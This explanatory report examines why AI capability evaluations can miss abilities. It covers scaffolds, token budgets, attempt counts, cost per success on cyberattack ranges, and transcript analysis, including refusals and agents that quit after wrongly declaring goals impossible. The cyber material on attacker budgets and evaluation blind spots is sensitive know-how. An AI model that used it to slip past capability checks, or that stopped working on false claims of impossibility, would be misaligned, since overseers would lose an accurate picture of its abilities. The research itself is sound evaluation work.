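| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The best scores in the two harnesses were 62.7% and 99.9%. At the same maximum effort, the difference is 36 points, and the higher-scoring run cost about $17,300, compared with $26,100 for the other. ARC Prize uses single runs rather than averages, so small differences within a column may be due to chance, but the differences between the columns are far too large for that. OpenAI had reported this kind of effect for the earlier model, and an independent tester has now found it on games that are not public.

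ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies through one minimal interface, and the Provider Adapter to see what a model can do with the features its developer designed for it. Only poor results with the Provider Adapter could support a claim that users could not get Astra to play these games well, because OpenAI offers those features to its customers. Comparing a score from one setup with a score from the other can exaggerate progress. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including The Next Web's own, set Astra's 99.9% with the Provider Adapter beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% with the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness.

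Context handling also affects tests of dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's cyber ranges are simulated networks in which an agent must plan an attack and carry it from one machine to the next, often using credentials it found earlier. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 did better on them when the harness used compaction, and concludes that testing without it would fail to bring out some models' full capabilities.

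The way evaluators count successes can hide such an effect. In the system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI counts a scenario as passed if the model succeeds in at least one of 16 trials, and the model passed 14 of 15 scenarios. Suppose compaction raised the success rate of a single trial from 30% to 60%. If trials were independent, the model would have a more than 99% chance of passing the scenario with or without compaction.

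### Why some scaffolds add so much and others nothing

Much of the disagreement between these results comes from how good the original setup was. The gains were large where it lacked something basic, such as memory of earlier reasoning. METR's default scaffolds had no known flaw of that kind, and METR compared the commercial scaffolds with whichever default suited the model better. Replacing one competent scaffold with another made little difference. The size of a gain, such as 30 points, therefore depends as much on the old scaffold as on the new one.

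The model's training probably matters as well. In METR's 2024 experiment, training turned a base model that could barely act as an agent into a usable one, and the scaffold added much less. Developers now train their models for agent work, but under particular conditions. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning in view and with summaries of long histories, so a harness that removes either puts the model in an unfamiliar situation. This would explain how METR and ARC Prize could both be right. Good training leaves less room for a clever scaffold to improve results, but it can also make an unsuitable scaffold more harmful.

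The effect also depends on the task. Compaction can help only if the history outgrows the context window, so it does nothing for a short question but may determine whether a long network attack succeeds. A fixed plan helps with a hundred similar budget requests but would help less on METR's suite, whose tasks come from dozens of different families. Starace's results only partly support this, since the harder questions widened the gap considerably for Opus but hardly at all for Haiku.

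No scaffold was best for every model. METR found signs that Opus 4.5 did better with a simple loop and GPT-5 with an elaborate one, while in Starace's study the elaborate scaffold clearly helped the Claude models on harder questions but not GPT-5.5. The studies used different tasks, tools and model versions, so their opposite results don't establish which scaffold a Claude model needs. Given these results, though, evaluators cannot safely assume that a scaffold that worked well for one model is good enough for the next.

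### When further scaffolds bring no gain

Suppose the shop's evaluators try three more scaffolds and the agent fails in all of them. They can conclude that none of the three removed whatever was stopping the agent. As with repeated runs, the result supports a broader conclusion only if the scaffolds don't all share a flaw. METR's comparison is fairly persuasive because ReAct, Triframe, Claude Code and Codex differ in design and several teams built them.

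Gains from one kind of change can also shrink while another kind would still raise the score a lot. In the Standard harness, raising Astra's reasoning effort from medium to high added 16.2 points, the next increase added 4.5, and the last added 3.4. With a different way of handling memory, the same model at the same effort scored 98.6%, whereas a reader could reasonably have expected from the earlier figures alone that the score would level off not far above 63%.

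A rough calculation shows how little a few attempts can rule out. Imagine that the evaluators pick *n* scaffolds at random from all those that a capable user might build, and none brings a large gain. They can then be 95% confident only that the share of scaffolds that would bring one is below

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If an agent fails a task with three scaffolds chosen at random, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of scaffolds that would succeed is 63%. The limit is 26% after ten failures and still almost 10% after thirty. Evaluators don't choose scaffolds at random, however. They learn more than these limits suggest if they start with the scaffolds most likely to work, and less if they stay with familiar designs. Even a small share of successful scaffolds can matter, because anyone can copy a published one.

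A score that stays at zero is especially hard to interpret. Suppose a new scaffold lets the shop's agent find the faulty line in eight runs out of ten instead of two, but the agent still never completes the repair. The score is zero both times. If the evaluators also gave credit for finding the fault, they would see the improvement and have a reason to continue. At the other end of the scale, the Provider Adapter scores for Astra are so close to 100% that evaluators could not use them to detect an even better harness.

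Evaluators can find some missing gains with methods that already exist. OpenAI was already using two settings in ChatGPT and Codex when it tried them on ARC-AGI-3, where they tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score, so a tester who had copied those products' settings would have found the improvement. OpenAI now gives evaluators specific guidance on getting the best performance from its models. If the shop's evaluators use the developer's recommended settings, add a scaffold of a different design, and still see no change, they have good reason to think that no well-known scaffold would make the agent succeed. They still need to leave a margin for gains from scaffolds that nobody has built yet.

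## How the token budget and the number of attempts change results

Even with a good scaffold, an agent fails if it runs out of tokens before it finishes. In the shop case, the agent reached its limit of 2 million tokens at the 28th step. If a skilled model needed 40 steps for the repair, it would use 4.1 million tokens, so it would fail in all ten runs, and more attempts at the same limit would not help.

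When a run ends at the token cap, evaluators learn only that the agent needed more tokens than they allowed. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026), which predicts how long agents will need for a task, treats such a run as a censored observation, an idea from survival analysis. If a patient is still alive when a medical study ends, the researchers know that the patient survived at least that long, but not how much longer. Similarly, if *T* is the number of tokens an agent needs to succeed and *C* is the cap, evaluators observe only min(*T*, *C*). When a run stops at *C*, *T* may be slightly higher, fifty times as high, or infinite because the model cannot do the task.

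Benchmarks usually record unfinished runs as failures. *CheckerBench* (2026), in which agents write programs that look for faults in other code, does this when it varies the time limit from 10 to 50 minutes. That is the right score for someone who needs a result within the limit, but it is poor evidence that the agent could not have finished with more time. *CheckerBench* also applies the shorter limits to existing runs instead of running the agents again, so its figures don't show how an agent would have worked if it had been told it had only 10 minutes.

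### Why a cap cuts off the longest tasks first

Tasks that take people longer generally need more tokens. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares human working time with the fewest tokens any observed agent needed, for 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of UK AISI's own cyber tasks. Token use rises roughly as a power of human time, with an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. If an agent can do a one-hour task with 1 million tokens, a cap of 2.5 million would stop it well before the end of a ten-hour task, which would need about 5 to 10 million.

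This comparison includes only tasks that some agent solved, so it leaves out tasks that need more tokens than anyone has allowed. The longest tasks may therefore need more tokens than the trend suggests.

For a single task, human difficulty is a much less reliable guide to token use. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), a study of coding agents, found only a modest correlation between experts' difficulty ratings and the number of tokens used (a rank correlation of 0.32, where 1 would mean identical rankings). Of the tasks that experts expected to take under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. A low token cap can therefore also stop an agent before it finishes some tasks that look short.

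A token cap can make a model fail a task it is able to do. UK AISI limits each of its narrow cyber tasks, which are self-contained exercises in finding and exploiting security weaknesses, to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare new models with old ones. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six tasks longer than eight hours under this cap, but not the sixth. Without the cap, it solved the sixth on every attempt.

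UK AISI knows that the cap understates what models can do. It keeps the cap partly because success rates without it are too high to calculate a time horizon. A cap that works for measuring a trend can therefore be too low to show that a model is unable to do a task.

### What larger budgets added

In March 2026, UK AISI and Irregular, a company that tests the cyber capabilities of AI models, published evidence that the usual limits had become too low. According to UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The 8% is a share of the tasks, not an increase in the success rate.

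The success rate rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled. UK AISI illustrates this with a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points, and the next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens per run. UK AISI cautions that its samples were too small for precise success rates, and that it could not separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's.

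The effect of the token budget is clearest on long tasks. One of UK AISI's cyber ranges simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model it tested completed the range with fewer than 30 million tokens. With up to 100 million, GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. Evaluators who capped each attempt at 10 million tokens would have recorded no completions by either model.

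In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at UK AISI examined whether larger budgets matter as much outside cybersecurity. They tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks, running each model ten times on every task. In five of those runs the model learned whether each answer it submitted was correct, and in the other five it received only an acknowledgement. The scaffold summarised long histories and allowed up to 999 submissions per run, but ended a run if another model judged that the agent kept submitting the same answer.

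The table shows how much the average score rose between a budget typical of published evaluations and the largest budget in the study.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 percentage points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 percentage points |
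| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 percentage points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 percentage points |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points on its own scale |

The two large gains varied greatly between models. McFadyen and colleagues report a spread of 11.0 points around the FrontierMath average, which is also based on only twelve problems.

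The budget matters in software engineering too. The small gains there are over typical budgets that are already in the millions of tokens. UK AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the same two software benchmarks by about 25%, and that performance on Humanity's Last Exam, where the budget stopped at 5 million, improved by about 22%. It does not specify whether these gains are relative or in percentage points. A model that starts at 40% would reach 50% with a relative gain of 25%, but 65% with a gain of 25 points.

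The scoring method also favours large budgets. McFadyen and colleagues count a run as successful if any of its submissions is correct, so extra tokens can raise a score but never lower it. When they counted only the first or the last submission in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. Counting any correct submission is realistic for an attacker who can see whether an attempt has worked, but not for a patient who cannot tell which of several medical answers is right.

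Agents can also waste a large budget. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* found that accuracy did not rise steadily with token use, and that in many expensive failed runs the agent kept returning to the same files without making much progress. High token use differs from a high token limit, though, since an agent may use many tokens because it is lost.

Newer models generally gained more from large budgets than older ones. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models in the study, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off at smaller budgets than the others. But on UK AISI's narrow cyber tasks, all ten models, including one from April 2025, were still improving at 50 million tokens.

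The token budget affects estimates of progress as well as individual scores. UK AISI estimates that the best models' 80% time horizon on its cyber tasks is about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. The longest task it described in the suite takes 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure is partly an extrapolation.

### One long run or several short ones

Evaluators can use the same number of tokens for several short runs or one long run. The ten shop runs used 20 million tokens in total, and each allowed 27 steps. A single run of 20 million tokens would have allowed 88. If the repair takes 40 steps, only the long run can succeed. If it takes 20 steps but depends on a lucky choice at the start, ten runs give the agent ten chances to make that choice, while in one long run it may keep working on a bad one.

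McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter runs that shared the same total budget, counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. Splitting the budget raised the average success rate from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 67% to 70% on SWE-Bench Pro, where ten short runs did not overtake one long run until the total budget reached at least 23 million tokens. A software agent has to read the code again in every new run before it can change anything. Newer models generally gained less from splitting the budget, and it lowered the scores of three of them on FrontierMath.

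*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) examined long runs on open-ended tasks, where solutions differ in quality instead of passing or failing. Agents improved quickly at first, then more slowly, and eventually did worse than independent attempts with the same number of tokens. Evaluators who test only long runs or only independent attempts may therefore miss a success that the other would have produced.

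### Unsolved problems in mathematics

*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a benchmark in which nearly every failed attempt ran out of budget before finishing. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, collected 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős with no known solution as of August 2026. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. It must write its proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check the argument. An early version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and four other models solved none.

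Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and some changes to the setup, and Astra solved three more problems. Its four successful attempts on those problems cost $363, $405, $617 and $1,384, so all four would have counted as failures under the official limit of $300. The changes to the setup may also have helped, so the larger budgets may not fully explain the new solutions.

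The extra spending produced no solutions on the other 63 problems. Astra made 172 attempts at them, between two and five on most. Epoch AI's attempts with Astra cost more than $220,000 in total, compared with about $20,000 for the official run. By late October 2026, Epoch AI listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved by someone, with or without AI. Astra had solved five of these, so at least twelve of the problems it failed were solvable. Nobody yet knows whether a better mathematician would have solved the other 51.

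The budget also had to cover writing the proof in Lean, which can take far more work than finding it. An earlier AI-generated solution to an Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean. A model could find a correct proof and still run out of money before producing a version the computer could check.

### What zero successes can rule out

Repeated failures limit how often an agent can plausibly succeed under the conditions of the test. Let *r* be the probability of success in one run. If the runs are independent, all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *r* is the value at which this probability falls to 5%, which gives the formula already used for untried scaffolds:

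*r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If the true success rate were higher than about 3/*n*, *n* failures in a row would occur less than 5% of the time. This approximation holds for large *n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Number of runs | Upper bound on the success rate if all fail | Chance of at least one success if the true rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 18% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 45% |
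| 100 | 3% | 87% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 98% |

The shop's ten failures are therefore compatible with an agent that makes the repair in a quarter of its runs. Even 100 failures do not rule out a success rate of 2%, since an agent with that rate fails 100 times in a row about 13% of the time. Over 200 attempts, the same agent succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%, so someone who can run that many would almost certainly get a result that ten attempts would probably miss.

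The bound depends on three assumptions:

- The runs are independent, with no shared cause of failure such as a broken test.
- The setup stays the same. If the evaluators change the prompt after every ten runs, they have ten small samples from different setups, and the bound for each is 26%.
- The runs are attempts at one task. If an agent fails once at each of 100 tasks, its average success rate across those tasks is probably below 3%, but the bound for any single task is 95%.

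The bound also applies only to success within the token cap, with the same scaffold and tools. If the repair takes 40 steps, which is more than 2 million tokens allow, the agent's success rate under that cap is zero. After 1,000 failures, the evaluators could correctly report that the rate is below 0.3%, but the same agent might succeed nine times out of ten with 20 million tokens.

Repeated attempts can also produce false successes. If a scorer wrongly accepts a bad answer with probability *p*, the chance that it accepts at least one of *N* bad answers is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. McFadyen and colleagues checked the model that marked Humanity's Last Exam and found one such error in 2,186 incorrect answers, a rate of about 0.05%. At that rate, ten attempts produce a false success about 0.5% of the time and 100 attempts about 5%. False successes are much more likely when an agent can guess. On a question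 with four options, ten random guesses include the right answer 94% of the time, so McFadyen and colleagues left out multiple-choice questions.

### What a success costs

As in the $1,000 break-in example, a model with a low success rate can be dangerous if attempts are cheap. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes measuring the expected cost per success, which is the average cost of a run divided by the success rate. On one of Irregular's cyber challenges, a model succeeded in 1.7% of its runs at an average of $3.81 per run, so each success cost about $224. On a harder challenge, it succeeded in 4.16% of runs at an average of $40.18 per run, or about $965 per success.

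Irregular argues that evaluators should treat such challenges as practically solved. This is reasonable for criminals who attack many poorly defended targets and lose little when an attempt fails, since they can pay for hundreds of attempts and need only one to work. But when a state's hackers want to enter one particular network unnoticed, a failed attempt may alert the defenders and close off the route, so the chance of success in the first few attempts matters more than the average cost.

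When every run fails, evaluators can't calculate a cost per success, but they can use the upper bound on the success rate to estimate a minimum. Suppose each run costs $20 and all 100 runs fail. The success rate is probably below about 3%, so a success probably costs at least about $680 on average. When there are many runs, this minimum is about a third of the total spending, because the success rate after *n* failed runs is probably at most about 3/*n*. Irregular contrasts a task that remains unsolved after $10,000 with one that evaluators abandoned after $2. By this calculation, a success on the first task probably costs more than about $3,300 on average, while the $2 spent on the second is too little to establish a useful minimum.

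Irregular considers zero successes a likely sign of a capability threshold and would judge any higher rate by its cost. But an agent with a 1% success rate has no successes in 100 runs about 37% of the time, so the difference between 0 and 1 successes can easily be luck.

The cost per success also depends on the token cap. With a very low cap, almost no run succeeds, so each success is expensive. As the cap rises, the cost per success falls until the extra tokens mostly prolong runs in which the agent has already made a fatal mistake. For example, a hypothetical agent might succeed in 0.5% of runs that cost $1, 5% of runs that cost $5 and 10% of runs that cost $20. The average cost per success would then be $200, $100 and $200, respectively.

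UK AISI suggests that evaluators look for the cap with the lowest cost per success. This cap is a good estimate of what an attacker trying to save money would use. It is less suitable for a negative result, because the agent in the example succeeds twice as often at the highest cap as at this one, and if no agent has solved a task, there is no cost per success to minimize.

### Whose budget the test should match

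One objection is that almost anything succeeds with an unlimited budget. If the chance of success in one attempt is above zero, however small, the chance of at least one success approaches 100% as the number of attempts grows. Even a program that typed random characters would eventually write the shop's repair. The claim that a model could do a task with enough tokens would then be true of nearly every model and nearly every task, and no failure could count as evidence against it.

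Evaluators should set the budget by what the relevant user could spend. Suppose an agent succeeds in one run out of a million and each run costs $20. A success then costs $20 million on average, which is far beyond a criminal group's means but within a wealthy state's. The evaluators can claim that the group could not get the result from this agent, but they can't claim the same about the state. For individual runs, Irregular likewise recommends basing the cutoff on the resources of the people in the threat model instead of an arbitrary number of steps.

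An evaluation budget matched to what attackers could spend should include a margin, because attackers may have more efficient agents than the evaluators do and because prices fall. In Irregular's example, a challenge that costs $500 to solve today might cost $50 a year later. Irregular therefore recommends either reporting token counts as well as dollar costs or repeating the tests regularly.

Evaluators can usually afford to match the budgets of individuals and small groups. UK AISI's cyber runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. Large budgets are harder to match. Evaluators would have to spend about $3 million on one task to show by failures alone that a success costs more than $1 million.

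### When the curve levels off

If the success rate stops rising as the token budget grows, a shortage of tokens is less likely to explain the remaining failures. The test is then more likely to detect the capability if the model has it, at least with the scaffold the evaluators used. A different way of handling memory can still raise a score that seems to have levelled off, as the results for Astra on ARC-AGI-3 showed.

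Evaluators have to decide how little a score must rise with the token budget before they call the curve level. McFadyen and colleagues call growth weak if the last doubling of the budget raises the score at a rate of less than 1 percentage point per tenfold increase, or about 0.3 points for the doubling. UK AISI's narrow cyber suite has 71 tasks with five runs each, so one extra success adds about 0.28 points. A curve with one extra success in the last doubling therefore counts as level, while two are enough for it to count as still rising, even though the gain is very small. But if the task is dangerous, even one late success could matter to a release decision.

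A plateau in a model's score supports a claim of inability only if the score is low. On the 32-step cyber range, the scores of both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview levelled off within 100 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues think Sonnet had reached the limit of its capability, while Mythos Preview was already completing most of the steps.

Partial credit helps evaluators measure the effect of the token budget, as it does when they compare scaffolds. The number of full completions of the range would have stayed at zero up to 30 million tokens, but counting completed steps would have shown earlier whether more tokens were helping.

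On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, at least 92% of unsolved runs stopped because the agent was repeating itself, so a higher token cap would probably have changed few of those results. On TerminalBench, more than a third of the unsolved runs with feedback reached the cap, as did every unsolved run in Epoch AI's official test, so a higher cap could have changed a much larger share of those results.

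UK AISI is trying to define minimum informative budgets, large enough for a failure to count as evidence that the model lacks the capability, by checking whether agents still solve additional tasks as the budget grows. For a task that no agent has solved, evaluators can roughly estimate the tokens needed from shorter tasks. Suppose the shop's agent needs 1 million tokens for repairs that take an engineer an hour, and the payment fault would take an engineer eight hours. If token use grows as the engineer's time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0, the agent should need between 4.3 and 8 million tokens. Ten failures with a cap of 2 million would then be unsurprising even for a capable model. Ten failures with a cap of 40 million, five times the higher estimate, would be much harder to attribute to the budget.

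## What transcripts show about the cause of a failure

A capable agent can fail for reasons other than a shortage of tokens. If the shop's hidden tests reject correct repairs, for example, a budget of 40 million tokens will not help. Evaluators can look for the cause in the transcripts of the failed runs. They can often see that something went wrong, such as a tool returning an error. It is much harder to tell whether the agent would otherwise have succeeded, which they need to know before they can blame the test for the failure.

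### From a failed run to a cause

Evaluators can estimate how common a problem is by reading a random sample of failed runs, but not by reading only the runs that look odd. If they read 30 randomly chosen failures and find no refusals, they can be 95% confident that refusals occur in less than about 10% of all the failures. This calculation uses the same formula as the earlier one for untried scaffolds.

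Reviewers look for the first decisive error in each run, the earliest point after which the agent had little chance of success. Later errors often just follow from it. Suppose the shop agent's search tool returns an error at step 6. The agent then opens files one at a time, fills its context window with irrelevant code, and edits the wrong module at step 27. Someone who read only the end of the run would conclude that the agent had misunderstood the payment code.

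The evaluators then assign a cause, perhaps using METR's categories of spurious, real and tradeoff failures. Kirgis and colleagues recommend writing a rubric, a step-by-step rule in plain language for deciding whether a label applies, and checking its labels against those of human readers on runs that weren't used to write it. They also recommend counting how often the same problem occurs in successful runs. If the search tool fails in 80% of the failed runs and in 80% of the successful ones, it probably doesn't explain why some runs failed and others succeeded. Even a large difference between those rates wouldn't show that the tool caused the failures, because harder tasks may need more searches and so produce both more tool errors and more failures. Kirgis and colleagues advise against causal claims without an experiment or something close to one.

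Evaluators can test whether a fault caused a failure by repairing the fault and running the agent again. When they label a failure "broken search tool", they imply that the agent would have done better with a working tool. If they fix the tool and the agent succeeds in seven of ten new runs, the label was right. If it fails all ten because it cannot work out how two payment requests overlap, the tool error was real but had hidden a limit that the repair did not remove, and it would have been wrong to excuse the failure based on the label alone.

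Evaluators need enough reruns to rule out luck. The agent failed all ten original runs. If it succeeds in two of ten reruns after the repair, that could still be chance. Even if the repair made no difference, two successes among the twenty runs would both fall in the last ten about 24% of the time. Seven successes would all fall there less than 0.2% of the time. Evaluators should also change one thing at a time. If they fix the search tool and double the budget together and the agent then succeeds, they can't tell which change mattered.

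When only the scorer is at fault, evaluators can often rescore the existing runs, because the agent's work is already recorded. Kirgis and colleagues mention a scoring bug that led METR to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance on one set of tasks by 16%. They also mention a benchmark that understated Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 17% because it accepted too narrow a range of numerical answers.

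### Faults in the test

Kirgis and colleagues read hundreds of transcripts and compared their findings with published reports from several testing organisations. They sorted the problems by the inference each one undermines.

| Inference from a score | What can make it wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The score reflects the capability | Copied answers, shortcuts, missing tools, faulty scoring, refusals | Web-browsing agents found the benchmark's own dataset online and copied the answers |
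| The capability will carry over to real use | A weak scaffold, a small budget, obstacles that stop every agent, work of poor quality | Pop-ups and CAPTCHAs held agents back on web tasks even as their other abilities improved |
| The agent is safe to deploy | Costly mistakes, broken rules, dangerous reasoning | Customer service agents refunded or charged more than double the correct amount |

The same fault can belong in different rows, depending on the claim. A low token limit undermines a claim about an agent's general skill at hacking. If the claim covers only this agent with this limit, the open question is whether the score predicts performance in real use.

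Earlier studies cited by Kirgis and colleagues found that tool-use errors account for more than half of the failed tasks in many agent evaluations. A tool-use error may come from the scaffold, as when a software package is missing, or from the model, as when it ignores a correct description of the tool, so such an error does not by itself make a failure spurious. Evaluators can distinguish the two causes by rerunning the tasks. Kirgis and colleagues describe a case in which the research organisation Transluce installed missing Python packages and raised performance on a cybersecurity evaluation by 10%.

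Their most detailed case is τ-Bench Airline, a test from the company Sierra for customer service agents. A second language model plays the customer, and the agent has to look up and change bookings while following the airline's written policy. For 13 models, Kirgis and colleagues measured the share of tasks on which the agent would succeed in all of five attempts. This is a strict measure, since an agent that succeeds at a task 80% of the time passes five attempts in a row only 33% of the time.

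They began with tasks that agents almost never solved and tasks on which the more capable agents did relatively badly. Poor results from capable agents are a useful warning sign. If the answer key contradicts the policy, for instance, an agent that follows the policy more carefully will fail more often. Two language models then read the transcripts alongside the policy and the answer key, and the researchers checked each task by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks:

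- In nine, the answer key required something the airline's policy forbade, such as cancelling a booking that did not qualify.
- In eight, the instructions to the simulated customer were ambiguous.
- In eight, the database, a tool or the grading was wrong. One tool for upgrading a passenger's cabin changed only the price.

Agents averaged 20.8% on all 50 tasks and 40.0% on the 25 sound ones, so Kirgis and colleagues conclude that the benchmark had understated performance by nearly 50%. The two averages imply that agents passed about 1.6% of the faulty tasks.

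But the researchers excluded the 25 faulty tasks instead of repairing them and rerunning the agents. The search for faults had started with the tasks that agents failed most often, and removing such tasks would raise the average score even if every task were sound. Agents would score about 40% on the full set if the repaired tasks proved as hard as the others, but 20% if they still failed all the repaired tasks. The case is strong evidence that the original failures on the faulty tasks showed very little about the models, but weaker evidence that the models could have done those tasks.

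OpenAI considers broken tasks common enough to be a standard risk, and advises evaluators to review samples of runs in every assessment.

The UK AI Security Institute found a different problem, refusal, in its 6,390 transcripts of hacking exercises. Its researchers read failed runs on ten tasks, measured the length and make-up of every transcript, then searched for particular phrases and had another language model label some of the messages. About 30% of one model's transcripts were around 800 messages long, and 95% of the model's messages in them were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". The model usually submitted this refusal as its answer, and it used the submission tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. By length alone, these runs looked like persistent attempts at a hard problem. The institute concluded that it could not comment on whether the model could solve tasks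 it had not attempted.

Other models gave up partway through, which the institute calls a soft refusal. They declared the task unsolvable, asked for help or told the user what to do next. The institute also found that two reasoning models from one developer hardly used their reasoning mode, although it had set reasoning to "high". The software could read nearly all the tool calls, so the large share of tool-use errors found in other evaluations is not universal. The institute acknowledges that its data do not show which of these problems a different prompt or scaffold would remove.

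### Agents that stop with budget left

*Stopping Is Not the Limit* (Kang, Gwon and Park, 2026) tested what happens when agents continue after giving up. The researchers ran two open-weight models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiMo-V2.6-Pro, on long security tasks with 16 graded goals each. Under the usual rule, a run ends as soon as the model replies without using a tool. Runs could last up to 2,000 turns, but 96.7% of DeepSeek's and 92.7% of MiMo's ended early on such a reply.

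In separate runs, the scaffold sent a fixed request to keep working after each of these replies, and summarised the history when it grew too long. The average number of goals reached rose from 3.07 to 4.90 for DeepSeek and from 3.02 to 5.39 for MiMo. Progress within single runs is more direct evidence that the agents had stopped too early. After first trying to stop, the agent reached at least one more goal in 53 of 116 DeepSeek runs and 22 of 41 MiMo runs.

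Continuing helped DeepSeek less over time. It reached an average of 1.57 new goals between turns 101 and 200, but only 0.04 between turns 501 and 600. By then, it was trying to stop in about 42% of its turns.

The models often wrote in their summaries that a goal was impossible. Counting each goal in each run as one observation, the agent later reached a goal it had judged impossible in 43 observations for DeepSeek and 18 for MiMo. A model's claim that a goal is impossible is therefore weak evidence that the model cannot reach it. If the shop's agent stops at step 15 and writes that nobody could reproduce the double charge, the evaluators should tell it to continue before they treat the failure as a limit of the model.

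Most of these judgements were never overturned. DeepSeek later reached 10.6% of the goals it had judged impossible, compared with 21.8% of the goals it had not. For MiMo the figures were 13.7% and 28.7%. This association does not show that the judgements caused the failures, since an agent may call a goal impossible because it is already stuck. The comparison also favours runs without such a judgement, because in those runs a goal counted whenever the agent reached it, while in the others it counted only if the agent reached it after the judgement.

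Kang and colleagues also had DeepSeek record such judgements as unproven conclusions, and restarted it from a summary whenever it kept trying to stop. On 21 of the tasks, it then reached 6.65 goals on average, compared with 6.14 when it could record the judgements as facts. This suggests that the wording of a summary can hold an agent back, but the difference is small and comes from one model with three runs per task.

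### A disputed failure: *The Illusion of Thinking*

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reported one of the best-known negative results about language models. The Apple researchers tested reasoning models, not agents. The models wrote out their reasoning and an answer but had no tools for running a program or checking a move.

The tests were four puzzles that the researchers could make gradually harder. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of *n* disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and the models had to list every move. In River Crossing, pairs of people cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. The third puzzle involved swapping the positions of checkers, and the fourth involved rearranging stacks of blocks.

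Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. Accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size on every puzzle. Near that point the models began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models fail to develop general problem-solving abilities for planning tasks.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the failures mainly reflected the experiment's design. Lawsen ran the tests, and the model Claude Opus wrote most of the comment.

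The criticism that some River Crossing puzzles were unsolvable was correct. The boat carried three people in puzzles with four or more pairs, and Lawsen cites an established result that a boat of this size makes the puzzle impossible for six or more pairs. An automatic scorer counted every attempt at these impossible sizes as a failure. Those zeros are not evidence that the model lacks the capability, because a perfect reasoner would also have scored zero. The results for two to five pairs are unaffected.

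**Output limits.** This criticism held only for very large puzzles. Lawsen estimates that each move in the Tower of Hanoi takes about 10 tokens to write, which gives these figures for the list of moves alone:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 9 | 511 | 5,110 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

With a limit of 64,000 tokens, no model could have listed the solution for 13 disks or more. But Lawsen acknowledges that most models' accuracy collapsed before nine disks, when the list would have taken less than a tenth of the limit. An earlier version of the comment assumed that models write out the whole list of moves at every step of their reasoning, which would have made them reach the limit with far fewer disks. Lawsen corrected the assumption after readers pointed out that it was false.

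Lawsen then suggests that the models could have continued but chose to cut their answers short, citing someone else's repetition of the experiment in which a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". This is plausible, because Kang and colleagues' agents often stopped early. Rerunning the experiment with nine to twelve disks and an instruction to write out every move would have tested it, but Lawsen reports no such test.

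Lawsen asked four models for a short program that prints the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks, instead of the solution itself, and reports very high accuracy with fewer than 5,000 tokens. There were too few trials for reliable statistics. The result shows that the models could produce a correct general method, but they may have remembered the program, because the puzzle is a standard programming exercise.

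Writing a program to solve the Tower of Hanoi is also a different skill from carrying out hundreds of moves without a mistake. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time, and never corrects itself, would complete all 511 moves for nine disks about 0.6% of the time. Shojaee and colleagues found that the models did no better when given an explicit algorithm, which fits the idea that they had trouble carrying it out.

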